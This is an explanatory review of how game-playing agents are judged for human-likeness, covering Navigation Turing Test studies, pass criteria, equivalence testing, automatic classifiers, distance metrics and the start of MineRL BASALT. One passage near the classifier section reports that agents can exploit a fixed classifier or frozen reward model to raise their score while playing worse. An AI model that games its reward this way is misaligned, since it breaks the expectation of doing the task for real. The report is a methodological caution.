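Human judges can object to things that no written rule covers, which simulated players cannot do. Hingston's *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (2010) describes an early competition that used human judges, the 2K BotPrize. The judges played the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004 against both people and bots and tried to identify which were which. From 2010, they marked their judgements by firing a special gun during the match. According to *Assessing Believability* by Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, some players then concentrated on judging and others on playing, so the judging interfered with the play.

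In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) had judges watch recordings instead of taking part in the game, and limited the behaviour to getting from one place to another. As in the game that Jelley and colleagues used, the character starts on an island and jumps to the main map. It then heads for a target, which the game places at random in one of 16 spots. Seven people who knew the map well recorded the human clips. They could move but not fight, and a small map on the screen showed them the target.

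Two agents trained by reinforcement learning did the same task. The symbolic agent received only numbers, such as its own position and the distance and direction of the target. The hybrid agent also received a coarse 32-by-32-pixel depth image of its surroundings. The researchers expected the hybrid agent to move more like a person because its information was closer to what a player sees.

### Paired clips and a forced choice

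In each trial, a judge watched two clips side by side and had to pick one in answer to "Which video is more likely to be human?" The judge then gave a reason and a level of certainty. Both clips in a pair had the same target, so judges could not use the route's difficulty as a clue. The researchers hid name tags and started every clip at the landing on the main map. They also cut the last one to three seconds of the human recordings, because the players stood still while stopping the recorder.

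Pairing the clips removes a bias that affects judgements of single clips. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes an earlier test by Laird and Duchi in which people watched single recordings of the shooter Quake. They were right in 16 of 18 judgements about humans but in only 27 of 48 about bots. Judges who lean towards answering "human" will get such a result even if they can barely tell the two apart. When judges must pick the human from a pair of clips, this leaning gives them no advantage.

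Devlin and colleagues recruited 60 judges through their own organisation's mailing lists and assigned 30 to each of two studies. Each judge saw ten pairs. Six compared a human with an agent (the hybrid agent in Study 1, the symbolic agent in Study 2), and four compared the two agents with each other. The researchers wanted the answers mainly to evaluate a classifier trained to make the same judgements.

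### Accuracy, and a shift between the studies

On average, judges picked the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one, where guessing would give 50%. The majority of judges was right about every pair that contained a human, so a group of viewers who vote may still identify an agent that fools one in five of them.

The difference between 84% and 77% is weak evidence that the hybrid agent was easier to detect. Devlin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046, but their means and spreads imply a two-sided p-value of about 0.1.

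When judges compared the two agents directly, they found the hybrid more human-like, as the researchers had predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If judges made every choice on a single scale of human-likeness, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict from the 84% and 77% accuracies that the hybrid wins only 39% of direct comparisons. It won 78% in Study 1 and 62% in Study 2. Chance and differences between the clips could explain part of the conflict, but the conflict is a reason not to rank agents by how often judges mistake each one for a human.

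The drop from 78% to 62% is a problem because judges in both studies answered the same question about the same two agents. The researchers had matched the characteristics of the clips across the studies and thought that differences between them were an unlikely cause. They suggest that earlier clips may have influenced the judges, through anchoring or mere exposure. The results are consistent with this explanation, since judges in Study 1 saw the hybrid agent in ten clips and the symbolic agent in four, judges in Study 2 saw the reverse, and each group judged the agent it had seen more often more favourably than the other group did. With 30 judges per study, the shift of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points, so it needs replication. If it replicates, human-likeness scores depend partly on what else the judge has just watched, and scores from studies with different mixes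 of clips are not comparable.

### A third agent that passed

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers also set out to build an agent that would pass. They watched the two existing agents and noticed three faults: the agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected.

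Milani and colleagues made the new agent by changing the hybrid's reward and actions. They called it the reward-shaping agent, after the practice of adding terms to a reward to guide behaviour. The original reward had encouraged only reaching the target quickly and alive. The researchers added penalties for swift camera turns, for touching a wall (0.05) and for covering too little ground in a step (0.01), while reaching the target earned 1 point. They also let the agent turn by 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 or 90 degrees to each side, instead of the hybrid's 30, 45 or 90, which allowed smoother curves.

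All three agents learned to reach the target in about 12 seconds, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain different verdicts. But the researchers changed the reward and the actions together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

Each judge saw six pairs of clips, each with one human clip and one clip from the same agent, and judges were not told the right answers. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the human clip, so 0.83 means five out of six. Uncertainty runs from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain).

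| Agent compared with a human | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval of the median | Median uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 1.92 |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 2.17 |

The results for the two older agents are close to those from 2021, which suggests that paid strangers can do this task about as well as the researchers' colleagues. The large fall to 0.50 shows that the new agent was much harder to tell from a human player, though not necessarily indistinguishable from one.

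### What the pass criterion lets through

Milani and colleagues proposed that an agent passes if the 95% confidence interval of the judges' median accuracy includes 0.5. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing 10,000 new sets of judges from the actual ones and measuring how much the median varies.

The median is insensitive to small differences here because a judge's score can take only seven values, from 0/6 to 6/6. Suppose that every judge has a 55% chance of being right on each pair. About 26% of judges will then score below 3/6, about 30% will score exactly 3/6 and about 44% will score higher. The median is still 3/6, as it is for any rate between about 42% and 58%. With 92 such judges, the agent would pass in more than 99% of repetitions of the study. An ordinary test on the mean of the same answers would detect the difference from chance about two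 times in three.

This is also why the interval from 0.50 to 0.50 has no width. The median could not easily move to the next possible value, so the narrow interval doesn't mean that the judges' accuracy is known exactly. The middle half of the judges scored between 2/6 and 4/6, which one would expect if the accuracy rate were 50% and, just about, if it were 55%. When Milani and colleagues drew samples of 50 judges to match the other two studies, the average interval ran from 0.44 to 0.63.

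The criterion has a deeper fault that replacing the median with a better statistic would not fix. A confidence interval that includes 0.5 shows only that the study failed to detect a difference, which can easily happen when there is little data. Suppose five judges get 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 pairs right out of six. Together they are right 77% of the time, the same rate as the judges who told the symbolic agent from humans in 2021. Yet the bootstrapped interval for their median reaches down to 0.5, so the agent would pass.

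### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a range that counts as close enough to guessing, such as an accuracy between 40% and 60%. The test assumes that the true accuracy lies outside this range, and the data have to rule that out on both sides. To check this, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and sees whether all of it falls inside the range. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. Drug regulators use the same reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

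The choice of margin depends on how much detection is tolerable. If judges recognise the human in a share d of the pairs and guess in the rest, their accuracy is d + (1 − d)/2. An accuracy of 60% then means that they recognise the human in one pair out of five. That may be acceptable for a background character but too much for an agent that takes over when a player's connection drops.

Here is how the two criteria would treat four invented studies, with six pairs per judge:

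| Judges | Mean accuracy | 90% interval | Median criterion | Equivalence within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 39% to 61% | pass | fail |
| 92 | 50% | 46% to 54% | pass | pass |
| 92 | 55% | 51% to 59% | pass, almost always | pass |
| 92 | 57% | 53% to 61% | pass, almost always | fail |

Twelve judges who score exactly at chance are too few to establish equivalence, even though their answers give no evidence against it. The study with a mean score of 55% shows equivalence within a margin of 10 points, but would fail with a margin of 5. Its judges can tell the agent from a human slightly better than by guessing, which is compatible with equivalence because the difference is small enough to fall within the 10-point margin.

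The real study had 92 judges, enough for an equivalence test. If their mean accuracy was near 50%, the new agent would probably have passed, at least for the clips they saw. Milani and colleagues report only medians and quartiles, so readers cannot run the test from the published figures.

The margin needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because an agent can also seem more human than people do. UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) reports that the two winning bots at the BotPrize each had a humanness rating of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%. The university called this a pass in its headline, but judges who consistently mistake the bot for the human have noticed a difference between them and misinterpreted it.

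### Ninety-two judges but six pairs

All the judges of an agent saw the same six pairs of clips. The bootstrap resamples only the judges, so its interval describes what would happen if more people of the same kind watched those six pairs. It doesn't cover how people would judge new clips, which someone who wants to use the agent in a game needs to know.

Some pairs of clips are easier to judge than others, and adding more judges does not average out this variation. Suppose the true accuracy varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The mean over six random pairs then has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of clips alone, compared with about 2 points from the choice of 92 judges. A 90% interval that allowed for the choice of clips would extend about 12 points either way, so no result could have shown equivalence within 10 points.

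An average of 50% can even result from clear but opposite verdicts on different pairs. If 80% of judges chose the human in three of the six pairs and only 20% did in the other three, judges would have noticed something in every pair, and in half of them the agent would have looked distinctly more human than the player. The median score would be 3/6 and the middle half of the judges would score from 2/6 to 4/6, as in the published results. Reporting the share of correct answers for each pair would show whether this happened.

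The sample is narrow in other ways too. The agent clips came from a single saved version of the agent, in one task on one map. The human clips came from the recordings published in 2021 and apparently from only three players. Because each pair had to share a target, the three agents were compared with different human clips, so part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.50 could come from differences between those clips.

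A stronger design with the same number of judgements would show each judge six pairs drawn at random from a pool of a hundred, taken from several training runs and a few dozen players. An analysis that treated both clips and judges as samples could then support a claim about the agent.

### What the judges looked for

Judges had to explain every choice. Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of these explanations, from the studies of the hybrid and reward-shaping agents, by the features they mentioned. Judges most often mentioned how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings, and whether it seemed to have a goal. They mostly expected a human to show more of each. Some judges mentioned collisions, some compared the clip with how they play themselves, and some cited only a feeling.

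Judges who got at least five of six pairs right mentioned smoothness about as often as the others, but the two groups drew different conclusions from it. The accurate judges more often described the human as smoother. The others more often took smooth movement as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly.

Judges gave nearly the same reasons for both agents. They still mentioned jerky movement when they watched the new agent, which its designers had trained not to be jerky, and the clue that had let them identify the hybrid no longer worked. The new agent may therefore have succeeded because its most conspicuous faults were gone, and judges with time to learn new clues might be able to identify it too. Such explanations should also be treated with caution in general, because people give them after choosing, and the feature they name may not be the one that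 swayed them.

Two of the researchers sorted the explanations into categories, with an average kappa of 0.84 on a first set of 53. This kappa measures how consistently the two applied categories they had discussed at length, not agreement among the judges. Neither navigation study reports how far the judges agreed about which clip was human. For the 2021 judges, accuracy gives a rough idea. If every judge is right 84% of the time on every pair, two of them will make the same choice 73% of the time, and at 77% they will do so 65% of the time. This calculation doesn't help when accuracy is 50%, as for the reward-shaping agent, because the judges might have been guessing or, as in the example of the 80% and 20% pairs, largely agreeing with each other.

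### Confidence and experience

Judges were as certain about the reward-shaping agent, which they judged correctly three times out of six, as about the symbolic agent, which they judged correctly five times out of six. Their median uncertainty was 2.17 for both, close to "somewhat certain". They were a little more certain about the hybrid agent, but no more accurate than with the symbolic one. Milani and colleagues suspect that clip length had an effect, since the hybrid's clips lasted 15.3 seconds on average and the symbolic agent's only 8.3. A researcher therefore cannot clean up such data by keeping only the confident answers. The medians don't show whether each judge was more certain when right than when wrong, which would be a more informative check.

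In all three of the 2023 studies, neither familiarity with action games nor familiarity with this game significantly predicted accuracy. Togelius and colleagues had argued that experienced players should find it much easier to recognise a bot, because they know what the game allows and how its bots tend to act. Milani and colleagues suggest that experience made no detectable difference because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect it to matter more in the full game.

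Here too, failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. Accuracy rose with general experience in all three studies, by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.04 per step on the questionnaire's scale. Roughly pooling these gives a rise of about 0.04 per step, with a standard error of 0.02. The evidence is borderline, but a rise of that size would add up to a useful advantage over several steps, so a game's regular players might have been better at telling the agents from humans.

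### Two meanings of "human-like"

The 2021 judges were asked which clip was more likely to show a human player. In 2023, Milani and colleagues instead asked, "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?" They wanted to find out how convincing the character was, rather than whether viewers could be tricked into thinking a person was controlling it. Togelius and colleagues make a similar distinction between believing that the character is a living being and believing that a human player is controlling it.

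These questions can have opposite answers. Experienced players often strafe (move sideways while facing forwards), but people rarely walk that way in real life. One judge rejected a character because its jump would have badly hurt a real person. Another chose a clip because the character bumped into a wall, as players do when they look away for a moment.

The researchers went back to the 53 explanations to see which question people had answered. In 40 it was unclear. Of the other 13, 11 referred to playing a video game, which was not what the question on the screen asked about, and only two referred clearly to movement in the real world. Milani and colleagues suspect that they caused this themselves by first asking judges how familiar they were with games. The instructions probably contributed too, because they told judges to assume that the human was a competent player who knew the map.

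The confusion affects what the accuracy scores mean. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the judge chose the clip recorded by a player. That is correct by definition if the question is who is at the controls, but the question about the real world may have no right answer, because a player with a keyboard doesn't move like a pedestrian. An accuracy of 50% could then mean that the agent moves as realistically as a human-controlled character, even if neither is realistic. It could also arise if judges with different readings cancelled each other out. Judges still detected the two older agents after the change of wording, but those agents had faults that counted against them under either reading.

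Milani and colleagues recommend asking judges both whether an agent looks as if a player were controlling it and whether it moves like a person who lives in the game world, so that the contrast is clear. Their alternative is to describe the situation judges should imagine. The first question matters for an agent that tests levels or fills in for a disconnected player, and the second for a character in a story.

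### Watching instead of playing

Milani and colleagues acknowledge that judges watching a recording cannot ask questions, as the judge in Turing's original test could. Their judges could pause and replay the clips but could not step into the agent's path to see what it would do. They give practical reasons for using recordings: a live test needs a judge and a human player at the same time, the game software was not public, and the pandemic ruled out inviting people to a laboratory. They also argue, mainly from the BotPrize, that live judging has a poor record.

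In its first two years, judges there played a ten-minute match against a human and a bot and rated both afterwards. For 2010, Hingston moved the judging into the match. Players judged each other with a special gun that had one firing mode for bots and one for humans. A correct shot killed the opponent and earned ten points, against one for an ordinary kill, while a wrong shot killed the shooter and took away ten points. This made the competition easier to run but gave players a reason to disguise themselves. Togelius and colleagues recount that a human player that year received the lowest humanness rating of any player, human or bot, because he had adopted a strategy to exploit the new rule. The organisers later stopped punishing wrong shots. In 2014, according to *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021), they added ratings by online viewers of recorded clips.

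This is a good argument against turning judgement into a weapon, but a weaker one against using players as judges. In the 2008 format, judges answered the questions after the match, and they rated every human above every bot. Hingston lists forgetting about opponents, stubbornness and a lack of planning among the signs that gave bots away in the first two contests. A viewer is unlikely to notice any of these in a ten-second clip of a character running to a target. The 2021 paper on believability proposes a less intrusive method, in which players report suspected bots through the kind of form that many online games already have. The more reports a bot receives, the less believable it is judged to be.

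Recordings are sensible for comparing many versions of an agent on one narrow skill, and Milani and colleagues recommend them as an initial step. Passing shows that people can watch the agent for about ten seconds without recognising it as an agent. Someone who plays beside it for an hour can also test how it reacts, by blocking its way, doubling back or waiting.

### Taken for human, or preferred

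Both navigation papers give more enjoyable games as a reason for wanting human-like agents, and both cite an experiment by Soni and Hingston. According to Hingston's summary, people found bots trained on recordings of human play more human-like and more fun to play against than standard scripted bots. But they also found the trained bots more challenging, which could explain why they had more fun. A few years later, a review of the field by Togelius and colleagues found no clear evidence that human-like characters make games more appealing.

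The navigation judges can't resolve this, because nobody asked them which character they would rather have in their game. They could easily have answered that question differently from the one they were asked. The judge who reasonably took a bump against the wall as a sign of a distracted human might still prefer a companion that doesn't bump into walls.

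## Automatic scores of human-likeness

An agent changes as it trains, and people have to judge each new version afresh. A program can easily recompute a behavioural metric for each version, but the metric can replace human judges only if it ranks agents as people would.

### An agent with the right averages

The simplest scores compare averages. Suppose that a person and an agent each cross a room in eight time steps, and a program logs their distance from the door in metres:

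| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Agent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The person and the agent both travel eight metres at an average speed of one metre per step, so the agent would get a perfect score for human-likeness on a measure based on path length and average speed. But the agent stops for one step and moves two metres in the next, which no person does when walking. Real agents have similar faults. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats shaking and spinning as typical examples and compares ways of training agents to avoid them in 14 games.

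In recordings from *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (Colbert and Saeedi, 2022), a reader could not pick out the human players from their step and wall-hit counts alone. In the game, a character collects tokens in a maze and avoids enemies. Two people, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and a scripted agent that knew where every token was all played the same 40 mazes. One person took 190 steps per maze segment, closer to the scripted agent's 163 than to the other person's 222. The same person hit 0.75 walls per segment, closer to the trained agent's 0.81 than to the other person's 0.46.

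### A classifier trained on who was playing

A program can also learn for itself which differences matter. In the automated Navigation Turing Test by Devlin and colleagues, a classifier receives a recording and returns the probability p that a person was playing. They trained it on 100 runs by four people and 198 runs by agents, minimising

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if a person really was playing and 0 if an agent was. Human opinion plays no part in this. The researchers used the judges' answers only in the final test, on clips from three other players and from a different saved version of each agent.

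The six classifiers took different inputs. Two used the character's coordinates and two used video frames; in each pair, one classifier looked at single moments and the other at sequences. The fifth used a drawing of the whole path from above, and the sixth used a "bar code" of the video, an image in which each frame is shrunk to a single line. To decide which of two clips was more human-like, the first four classifiers labelled many short pieces of each clip and chose the clip with the larger share of "human" labels. The last two gave each clip a single probability of being human and compared the two probabilities.

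| Input | Human against agent | Hybrid against symbolic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, one moment at a time | 0.850 | 0.475 |
| Coordinates, in sequence | 0.850 | 0.400 |
| Video frames, in sequence | 0.767 | 0.425 |
| Bar code of the video | 0.717 | 0.475 |
| Video frames, one at a time | 0.633 | 0.225 |
| Path from above | 0.583 | 0.525 |

Identity accuracy, in the first column of results, is the share of the 12 human–agent pairs in which the classifier picked the human clip, averaged over five training runs. The paper also reports how often the classifier agreed with the majority of judges on these pairs. These figures are identical to the identity accuracies because the majority picked the human clip every time. The 0.850 is therefore evidence that the classifier can tell human clips from agent clips, but not that it responds to the same things as people do.

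The last column covers the eight pairs in which judges compared the two agents with each other. No classifier agreed with the majority of judges clearly more often than the 50% expected by chance. For all six classifiers, the rank correlation between the classifier's output and the share of judges who agreed with the majority was negative within these pairs.

A classifier trained to separate people from agents can fail at this comparison because, like ALIGN-GAP's reward model, it can use any feature that separates the two groups, including features that the agents share. For example, if both agents turned only by a few fixed angles, a classifier that detected those angles could identify either agent every time but would have no basis for choosing between them. Both agents are also labelled 0 in training, so any remaining difference between their scores comes from imperfect training.

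Pooling the results would hide the classifier's failure on comparisons between agents. Its agreement with the majority is 0.850 on 12 pairs but 0.475 on the eight that compare agents, which gives a respectable-looking 70% across all 20. A developer who wants to know whether today's version of an agent is more human-like than yesterday's needs the comparison between agents, where the classifier is no better than chance. However, eight pairs are few, and a classifier that truly agreed with people 70% of the time would still get half of them or fewer right about one time in five. The judges were also divided about these pairs, so their majority is a noisy target.

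One of the two best classifiers received a single position at a time, so it had no information about speed, smoothness or turning. It can only have learned which places people and agents each tend to pass through. That works on a familiar map but would probably fail on a new one. It also has little to do with smooth movement, which judges in the later navigation study mentioned most often.

Devlin and colleagues advise against using the classifiers directly as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier, just as agents raised the score of a frozen reward model while playing worse. A fixed classifier can mislead even if no agent trains on it. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) evaluates simulated users with a classifier trained on people and one baseline program, and warns that a new method can score above 0.5 without matching people any better. This may have happened in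 *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), which uses cognitive tasks instead of games. Its classifier labelled Centaur, a model trained on a large set of human choices, as human in 44% of runs, and no other model in more than 20%. But the classifier's training data included runs by rival models and none by Centaur, which may have made the rivals easier to detect. A second measure in the paper does support the result, since Centaur differed from people by an average of 0.44 standard deviations across the measured features, and the other models by at least 1.07.

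### Testing whether two sets of movements differ

Colbert and Saeedi use a statistical test instead of a classifier. They cut each run into short movements of 4, 8, 16 or 32 time steps and subtract each movement's starting position, so that a movement counts the same wherever it happens. This gives a large set of movements for people and another for the agent. In the room example, the test could detect the freezing and lunging, because the agent is in the wrong place halfway through every two-step movement. The test would miss them if the program logged only every second step.

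To compare a sample x of human movements with a sample y of agent movements, they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here k is the similarity of two movements, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 the more they differ. The first two terms measure how similar movements are within each sample, and the third measures how similar they are across the samples. If people and the agent move alike, the terms roughly cancel.

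The researchers draw a sample from each set, calculate the distance between the two samples and repeat this 1,000 times. A chosen share α of these distances fall below a value δ. The researchers then mix the two sets, draw pairs of samples from the mixture and calculate another 1,000 distances. The p-value is the share of these new distances that exceed δ.

If people and the agent move alike, mixing their samples changes nothing and p comes out near 1 − α, or 0.9 when α is 0.1. If they move differently, samples from the separate sets lie further apart than samples from the mixture, and p falls towards 0. This p is neither an ordinary p-value nor the probability that the agent is human. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same source, and when they do, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and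 1. Here p settles near a value that the researcher chose, so the usual threshold of 0.05 has no special meaning.

To show that the test agrees with people, Colbert and Saeedi applied it to the recordings published with the Navigation Turing Test. With α at 0.1 and movements of four steps, comparing two random halves of the human runs gave a p of 0.905. Compared with the human runs, the hybrid agent had a p of 0.196 and the symbolic agent 0.086. The hybrid agent had the higher p in all 12 combinations of α and movement length, and the judges had also found it more human-like in direct comparisons of the two agents.

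The 12 results all come from the same recordings and concern only which of two agents is more human-like, so a random guess would be right half the time. The test also compared whole sets of runs, which is easier than the classifiers' task of deciding which of two particular clips looked more human. When judges compared each agent with a person, they mistook the symbolic agent for the human slightly more often, which is the opposite order.

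Nobody judged the agents in the maze game. The scripted agent's p was 0 in every setting, which fits the researchers' impression of how it moved. The trained agent's p was higher than the p between the two human players in 7 of 12 settings, so the agent seemed more similar to the players than they were to each other. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers compared the agent with the pooled recordings of both players, which cover a wider range of movement than either player alone. Two players are also too few to show how much people normally differ.

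The main weakness of p as a measure of similarity is that it depends on the size of the samples. An earlier, more powerful version of the test gave p-values that were almost always 0, and Colbert and Saeedi deliberately weakened it so that p could still rank agents. With large enough samples, any real difference drives p to 0, however small it is. An ordinary two-sample test shows this with simple numbers. Suppose that agent A differs from people in average turning speed by 0.1 standard deviations and agent B by 0.3, and that the samples show exactly these differences:

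| Agent | Difference from people | Movements per sample | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 100 | 0.48 |
| A | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| A | 0.1 | 10,000 | below 0.000001 |
| B | 0.3 | 50 | 0.13 |

A researcher who tested agent A with 1,000 movements and agent B with 50 would conclude from the p-values that B is more human-like, although B differs from humans three times as much. Colbert and Saeedi used samples of 250 in one game and 1,000 in the other, so the p-values from the two games are not directly comparable. The size of the difference is a better measure of similarity, because more data makes it more precise without pushing it towards a fixed value.

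Researchers may rely on a significance test even when they have measured an agent's distance from humans. *Deep Persona* (2026), which concerns role-playing characters in dialogue, calculates how far an agent's four scores lie from the human average, then calls the agent statistically indistinguishable from people if p exceeds 0.05. If the four scores are uncorrelated, an agent could lie 1.5 standard deviations from the human average on each and still pass.

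### Distances between trajectories

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports distances directly and compares them with a survey. Its agents control a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen or moves a ball, rather than playing games. The paper's method, MAQ, learns a small catalogue of short action sequences from recordings of people, and the agent picks sequences from the catalogue instead of single actions. The researchers compared seven agents. Six used one of three standard learning algorithms (IQL, SAC or RLPD), each with and without MAQ, and the seventh only imitated the recordings.

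The first of their two distances is dynamic time warping. It lines up two recordings step by step, letting either one wait while the other moves on, and adds up the distances between matched steps. It uses the alignment with the smallest total:

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1),

where d(i, j) is the distance between step i of one recording and step j of the other. The value of D at the last step of both is the result.

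The second is the Wasserstein distance, which treats the recorded steps as sets of points. It is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. Because this measure ignores order, a hand that passed through all the right positions in reverse order could get a perfect result. The researchers calculated both distances separately for states (the positions of the hand and the object) and actions (the commands to the hand's joints).

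The choice between comparing states and comparing actions can reverse a ranking. In the room example, time warping on positions puts the agent at a distance of 4 from the person, because the agent skips four of the person's positions and each is one metre from the nearest match. A second person who walks normally but one metre to the side is at a distance of 9, one metre for each recorded position. The Wasserstein distance also ranks the lurching agent as closer to the first person, at 0.44 metres compared with 1 metre for the second person. If the program compares step lengths instead of positions, time warping gives 8 for the agent and 0 for the second person.

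Guo and colleagues convert each distance into a score:

score = 1 − (agent's distance − human distance) / (random agent's distance − human distance).

The agent's distance is its average distance from human recordings that the researchers kept out of training, and the human distance is the average distance between those recordings. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to the recordings as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no closer than an agent acting at random.

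There were only three such recordings per task, and a score of 1 seems too strict a standard. The paper also lists distances for the 22 human recordings used in training. If these are distances from the same three recordings, as they appear to be, real human behaviour would average only about 0.62 for time warping on states, and the best agent averaged 0.63. The scores may be this low because the human distance includes each recording's distance of zero from itself, which would lower an average over three recordings by a third. The published time-warping figures are roughly consistent with that.

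### Ranking by distance and ranking by people

Nineteen evaluators took part in the two-stage survey. In the first stage, they saw a human recording beside a clip of an agent and had to pick the human, once for each of the seven agents in each task. In the second, they picked the more human-like clip in each pair of a tournament with up to 17 pairs, where both clips in a pair could show agents. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

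| Agent | Time warping, states | Time warping, actions | Taken for the human | Tournament wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAQ+RLPD | 0.56 | 0.78 | 39% | 71% |
| MAQ+SAC | 0.56 | 0.76 | 34% | 61% |
| MAQ+IQL | 0.63 | 0.82 | 32% | 61% |
| Imitation only | 0.16 | 0.49 | 24% | 43% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.34 | 24% | 38% |
| SAC | −0.49 | −0.26 | 19% | 14% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.52 | 13% | 38% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the survey is consistent with the distances. This is true for the effect of MAQ, since all three MAQ agents beat the other four on every measure in the table. Within each group, however, the survey and the distances show little agreement. Among the agents without MAQ, IQL is closest to people on both time-warping scores and both Wasserstein scores, yet evaluators mistook it for a human least often. Among the MAQ agents, MAQ+IQL is closest on all four scores, but evaluators preferred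 MAQ+RLPD.

The Spearman correlation between the time-warping distance on actions and the survey results is 0.67 for the first stage and 0.87 for the tournament. A metric that separated agents with MAQ from those without it, but ordered the agents within each group at random, would average 0.75 if people's ranking had no ties. As with the classifiers, one easy distinction accounts for most of the apparent success, so the correlations are weak evidence that the distance captures anything finer than the presence of MAQ.

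The survey is too small to rank the agents reliably within each group. If every evaluator answered every question, each agent's first-stage result is based on 76 answers, and a rate of 39% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The gap between 39% and 32% could easily be chance. The gap between IQL's 13% and the imitator's 24% is borderline significant.

If the disagreement over IQL is real, its failures at the tasks may partly explain it. IQL completed its tasks in 14% of attempts, compared with 68% for RLPD, but the distances don't directly measure success. Evaluators did notice failures, and some comments on unconvincing clips complained that the hand could not even lift the hammer. Failure can't be the whole explanation, because the imitator succeeded even less often than IQL and still did better with evaluators.

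The human recordings won 74% of their tournament comparisons, and Guo and colleagues describe MAQ+RLPD's 71% as comparable. But these win rates include wins over weak agents. When evaluators compared MAQ+RLPD directly with a human recording, they identified the human 61% of the time. Even this direct comparison is hard to interpret, because a recording of a person can fail to look especially human. On the pen task, only two evaluators ranked the human recording first, while six ranked MAQ+IQL first.

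A later study, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), used a similar survey with 22 evaluators. The researchers ranked each agent's 25 runs by a score that combined success with human-likeness, then drew the clips from the top five. They applied the same rule to every agent, so the selection favoured none of them. But evaluators saw only each agent's highest-scoring runs, so their answers are not an independent check on the score and don't describe the agents' typical behaviour.

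### Automatic scores and human ratings in recent studies

Few recent studies of games report an automatic score of human-likeness alongside human ratings of the same agents. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a simulation of daily life, with goals such as preparing dinner. A language model gave the paper's agent 90 points out of 100 for naturalness, against 64 for the next best. In a study with 94 participants, those who compared the agent with real human behaviour judged the agent more human-like 43% of the time from written descriptions and 46% from videos of movement. The naturalness score therefore can't be read as the percentage of people who would find the agent convincing.

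*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) reports both human ratings and win rates. Of 15 players, nine chose an agent with a language-model planner as the most human-like, five chose an agent trained only by reinforcement learning, and one chose a scripted agent. Against human teams, the agent with the planner won 25.6% of matches, the reinforcement-learning agent 1.1% and the scripted agent 13.3%. Win rate therefore ranks the last two agents in the opposite order to the players' votes, although the difference between five votes and one could be due to chance.

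The closest match is *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (Smid, van der Putten and Plaat, 2025), which built a simplified version of a turn-based strategy game and trained opponents on each player's own recorded moves. According to the records of play, the opponents imitated defensive behaviour well, but not attacks. Players' reports agreed on defence, as they recognised their own retreating tactics in the opponent. Players were also more satisfied than with the standard opponent, but the imitation may not be the reason. The standard opponent followed fixed rules and attacked whenever a target was in range, and the new mode also had a different map and gave the opponent the same units as the player.

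## Minecraft tasks ranked by paid raters

If no automatic score ranks agents as people would, researchers can pay people to compare the agents, then calculate a ranking from their answers. The organisers of the MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competition did this in 2021 and 2022 with agents that play Minecraft, a game of exploring and building in a world made of blocks. Raters mainly judged which agent had done a task better, which for most of the tasks is partly a matter of taste.

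### Why the tasks have no programmable reward

Teams submitted agents for four tasks. In FindCave, the agent has three minutes to find a natural cave and end the game inside it. In MakeWaterfall, it has five minutes to build a "beautiful" waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. In AnimalPen, it must fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house. In House, it has 12 minutes to build a new house in the style of the village and then turn round slowly to show it off. The agent must not harm the village in AnimalPen or House.

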